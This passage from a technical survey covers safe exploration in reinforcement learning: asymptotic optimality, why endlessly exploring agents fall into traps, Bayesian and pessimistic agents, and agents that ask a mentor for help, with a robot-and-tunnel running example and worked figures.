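Most regret bounds avoid the problem by assuming that the environment has no traps or that the agent starts over in each episode. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed for these conditions eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying actions at random. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) gives an example in which no policy can learn the best behaviour online, and shows that learning becomes possible if the agent can keep returning to all the states that matter in the long run.

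### Judging an agent from where it ends up

A weaker goal is to ask only that the agent eventually behaves as well as it can from its current position. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions of this goal. After each step, they compare the agent's expected discounted future reward with the most that any policy could earn from the same point. An agent is

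- strongly asymptotically optimal if this shortfall tends to zero in every environment in a given class;
- weakly asymptotically optimal if the average shortfall over all steps so far tends to zero.

For example, suppose a robot takes an inferior detour at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It makes only 20 detours in a million steps, so its average shortfall tends to zero. But the shortfall just before each detour never shrinks, so the robot is only weakly optimal. If it instead takes the detour with probability 1/t at step t, it makes about 14 detours in a million steps and keeps making them forever. Its shortfall still tends to zero, because the chance of a detour in the near future tends to zero.

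Lattimore and Hutter prove that, for any computable discount, no deterministic agent can be strongly optimal in every deterministic computable environment. With the usual discount γᵗ, a weakly optimal agent exists, but no computer could run it. A later agent called Inq explores at random times and is strongly optimal even in stochastic environments.

Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent can count as optimal under both definitions after an irreversible mistake. Once the tunnel has flooded, every policy earns zero, so the robot's shortfall is zero from then on.

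### Why endless exploration reaches the trap

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that even this lenient goal is dangerous. They consider agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including stochastic ones. Their one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, is that the agent's future reward never approaches the maximum possible.

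They prove that, for a strongly optimal agent, any given event will with probability one either happen or eventually stop being accessible. The event could be the agent's own destruction. An event is accessible infinitely often if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some fixed k-step plan would cause the event with probability at least ε.

Cohen and colleagues call the agent destroyed if an event they call "destruction" happens, and incapacitated if that event becomes inaccessible. They leave "destruction" open, but suggest it could mean that all future rewards are zero or that the agent's actions no longer affect anything. They justify the term "incapacitated" by arguing that a capable agent in the real world would have to lose many of its abilities before it could no longer destroy itself.

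The proof first shows that the agent must try every plan infinitely often. Suppose it drives down the ramp into the canal only twice and then stops, although it keeps passing the ramp. Suppose also that a second environment is identical until the third plunge, which brings the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes a third plunge, so it observes and does the same things in both environments. In the second, it repeatedly passes up a nearly perfect future, so its shortfall does not tend to zero. But the second environment is also computable, which contradicts the assumption that the agent is optimal in every computable environment.

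Each attempt at a dangerous plan destroys the agent with probability at least ε, so the chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.01, this bound is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. The theorem is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents. Destruction either happens or stops being regularly accessible, meaning accessible on a fixed share of steps.

The theorem does not specify when the agent will be destroyed, and an agent that explores rarely could last a long time. "Incapacitated" may also be too strong a word for some cases. If the town builds a permanent fence along the canal, drowning becomes inaccessible, but the robot can still deliver parcels.

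### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

The theorem does not apply to an agent that gives up on asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that starts with a probability for each possible environment, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and maximises its expected discounted reward.

The agent has two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second either gives 0 forever, or gives 0 until some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second action giving 0 forever, and probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to its rewards of 1 starting at step i. The discount factor is 0.9, and values are scaled so that a reward of 0.5 forever has value 0.5.

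At step 0, the second action has a 25% chance of paying immediately. If it doesn't, the agent loses one step's reward and goes back to the first action, which leaves a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Trying it once is worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875,

which is more than 0.5, so the agent should explore.

Suppose the agent tries the second action at step 100 and earns nothing. The probability that it will never pay is now 102/103. Another attempt is worth at most

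(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 = 0.455,

which is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again. If the second action starts to pay at step 150, the agent loses half the available reward forever.

A Bayesian agent with different initial probabilities might have tried again, but it might also drive straight into the tunnel. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows how much this choice of probabilities matters, even for agents that consider every computable environment. Some initial probabilities put nearly all the weight on a world where one first action leads to heaven and the other to hell. The designer's choice then determines the agent's first action, before it has any data.

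### Pessimism with a mentor

The agent can also get the missing knowledge from a mentor, such as a human operator, who chooses actions on request. Cohen and colleagues present an agent called Mentee that asks for help more often when it expects to learn more from watching the mentor. In the long run, it gets at least as much reward as the mentor would from the same position, and its probability of asking tends to zero.

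Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that deducted 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee queried the mentor on about 7% of steps and scored higher than the mentor did. It also outscored Inq and two other asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. But Mentee is not guaranteed to avoid traps, because it can misjudge an action it chooses itself.

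Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, add such a guarantee. Their agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the top ones until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level β. It then follows the policy whose worst-case value across those models is highest.

Suppose β is 0.95 and the robot assigns 90% probability to the town with the rich district and 10% to the town with the trap. It must include both models for their total probability to exceed 95%, so the tunnel's worst-case value is zero and the robot stays on the road. If the trap had a probability of only 4%, the robot would drop that model and drive into the tunnel.

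The robot asks its mentor for help when the worst-case value of every policy is zero. It also samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor according to their probabilities, and asks for help if they predict that the mentor would do better by more than a random margin.

The safety proof uses the same device as the proof that curiosity kills, with an imagined hell in place of an imagined heaven. For any event that has never happened, consider a model that matches the true environment until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. No data can count against this model in favour of the true one while the event has not happened. If β is high enough to keep the model in the set, the agent never chooses to cause the event. The probability that it ever does so without the mentor is at most

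(1 − β)/q,

where q is the model's initial probability. With q = 0.001, a β of 0.99999 limits this probability to 1%, but the bound says nothing if β is 0.99.

The designer does not have to describe the event, as long as a program within a chosen computing limit could recognise it. However, the agent's models must include the true environment, and actual rewards must never fall to zero. The mentor needs no particular skill, but the guarantee covers a disaster only if the mentor would not cause it.

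This pessimism applies to good events too. If the mentor never enters the tunnel, a sufficiently pessimistic robot probably never will, even in the town where the tunnel leads to riches, and so it loses 0.5 a day forever. The robot can still outperform its mentor at familiar tasks. In one example, a mentor tosses a coin to choose between actions that earn 1 and 0.5, and the agent learns to favour the better one.

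Cohen and Hutter don't establish how quickly the agent catches up with its mentor or stops asking. The agent would also need too much computation to run with most realistic sets of models.

### An adviser who sometimes takes the best action

Kosoy proves a regret bound against the best possible policy, using stronger assumptions about the adviser. In every state, the adviser must never take an action that destroys long-term value and must take a long-term optimal action with probability above some ε. The agent considers a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the adviser's behaviour. It takes an action itself only if the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. Otherwise, it delegates the decision to the adviser.

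This lets the robot learn whether the tunnel is safe. Suppose the adviser has a 10% chance of entering each day in the town where the tunnel leads to the rich district, and never enters in the town where it is a trap. If the robot delegates every day in the first town, the adviser takes it into the district after about ten days on average. The chance of waiting more than 44 days there is less than 1%, so if the adviser hasn't entered by then, the robot can conclude that the tunnel is a trap. Over 1,000 days, the robot's expected regret is about 9 in the first town and zero in the second. Without an adviser, the two figures had to add up to at least 500.

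Kosoy measures the horizon as 1/(1 − γ). Regret is of order (1 − γ)^(−3/4), and the number of delegations is typically of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, these are about 32,000 and 32 for a horizon of a million steps. But the constants grow quickly with the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, four actions and ε = 0.1, the regret bound is lower than the largest possible regret only for horizons above 32 million steps, even with the theorem's unspecified constant set to 1.

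### Asking in unfamiliar situations

A robot in a real town never sees the same situation twice, so it has to decide when a mentor's earlier advice still applies. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) assumes that advice carries over between similar situations. If two situations are a distance D apart, using the mentor's action from one in the other raises the chance of catastrophe by at most LD, for some constant L.

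This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which an agent asks for help tends to zero, then in some problems it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though its mentor never would. Suppose situations lie on a line of length 1, divided into 10,000 sections, and the safe action in each section is unrelated to the others. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million steps has no advice for at least 90% of the sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong on about 450,000 steps. With L = 1, each mistake can carry an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 0.001%.

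The mentor's policy must therefore also belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One example is the class of rules that allow crossing ice only above some thickness. For this class, the proof assumes that situations do not cluster too tightly. The agent predicts the mentor's choice and asks for help at random steps to improve its predictions. It also asks before taking any action that it has never seen the mentor take in a similar situation. If it has only seen the mentor cross ice at least 30 cm thick, it asks before crossing ice 20 cm thick.

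*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Suppose one number describes each situation, L = 1 and the robot runs for a million steps. Ignoring other constants and logarithms, it asks for help about 32,000 times and makes about 32 mistakes. Each mistake occurs in a situation within 0.001 of one where the mentor took the same action, so it adds at most a 0.1% risk of going permanently off course, and the total risk is about 3.2%. Going off course can lose the reward from all the remaining steps, so expected regret is about 3.2% of a million, or 32,000.

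When n numbers describe each situation, regret and requests for help both grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps. For n = 10 and a million steps, the agent asks for help more than half the time, and halving its average regret per step takes about 4 million times as many steps. The agent must also measure the distance between situations perfectly. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

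The table compares the four guarantees, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Result | What the helper must provide | Requests for help | Benchmark | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | Any policy that avoids the disaster | Probability tends to 0 | Mentor, from the agent's current position | Matches or exceeds the mentor in the limit, probably without causing new events |
| Kosoy | Only safe actions, and sometimes the best one | (1 − γ)^(−1/4) | Best policy | Regret of (1 − γ)^(−3/4) |
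| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | A policy from a known, learnable class | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) | Mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe | Shortfall of T^(−1/(2n+1)) |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | A policy from a known, learnable class | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | Mentor, from the same starting state | Regret of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

The benchmark in the last row detects when a robot gets trapped but its mentor would not have. Cohen and Hutter's performance guarantee misses this failure because it compares the robot with a mentor who takes over from the robot's current position. If the robot is already in a flooded tunnel, the mentor would earn no reward there either. Their agent relies on a separate safety guarantee to stay out of the tunnel.

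### Do these results refute safe exploration?

The two towns show that no method can guarantee both safety and low regret without knowledge that could distinguish them. Assuming a simpler world helps only if the assumption excludes one of the towns. Earlier guarantees do assume knowledge that distinguishes the towns, since a known safe subgraph with a list of possible next states, or a perfect filter, already reveals whether the tunnel is a trap.

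The theorem about curiosity is easier to resist because its proof relies on strange environments. An engineer could reasonably accept a robot that would do badly in an environment where the third plunge into the canal brings endless reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that an advanced agent in the real world cannot rule out any computable environment. But a Bayesian agent can consider such an environment possible and still assign it too little probability to justify the plunge. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against asymptotic optimality as a goal but a weak one against cautious exploration. Cohen and colleagues also conclude that researchers need different goals.

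Kosoy argues that requiring prior knowledge is not very restrictive, since people already have it for any task they can do. The difficulty is getting it into the machine. This argument works for surgery or driving, but perhaps nobody knows what lies beyond a new tunnel. In that case, a careful mentor would stay out, and so would a robot that learns from that mentor, whichever town they are in.

The form of the help also matters. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may never stumble into a complicated sequence of dangerous actions, yet may fail to recognise such a sequence when a machine begins it. An operator who only watches and intervenes might therefore miss the danger, but an agent that avoids doing anything new without its mentor does not depend on the operator to spot it.

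Even without a mentor, an agent may know where it is safe to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* studies an agent that can always abstain without penalty and knows one situation in which acting is beneficial. The benefit changes only gradually between similar situations. If acting earns 1 in the known situation and the benefit falls by at most 0.1 per unit of distance from it, acting is harmless anywhere within 10 units. The agent can learn there and abstain in unfamiliar situations.

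Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent might also learn from bad but survivable experiences, as a person becomes more careful about food after serious food poisoning. If tunnels that flood also tend to have wet entrances, a robot that has skidded in a puddle might have reason to stay out of tunnels with wet entrances. But it would need to know that puddles and floods are related, and it cannot safely learn this by entering tunnels to compare them.
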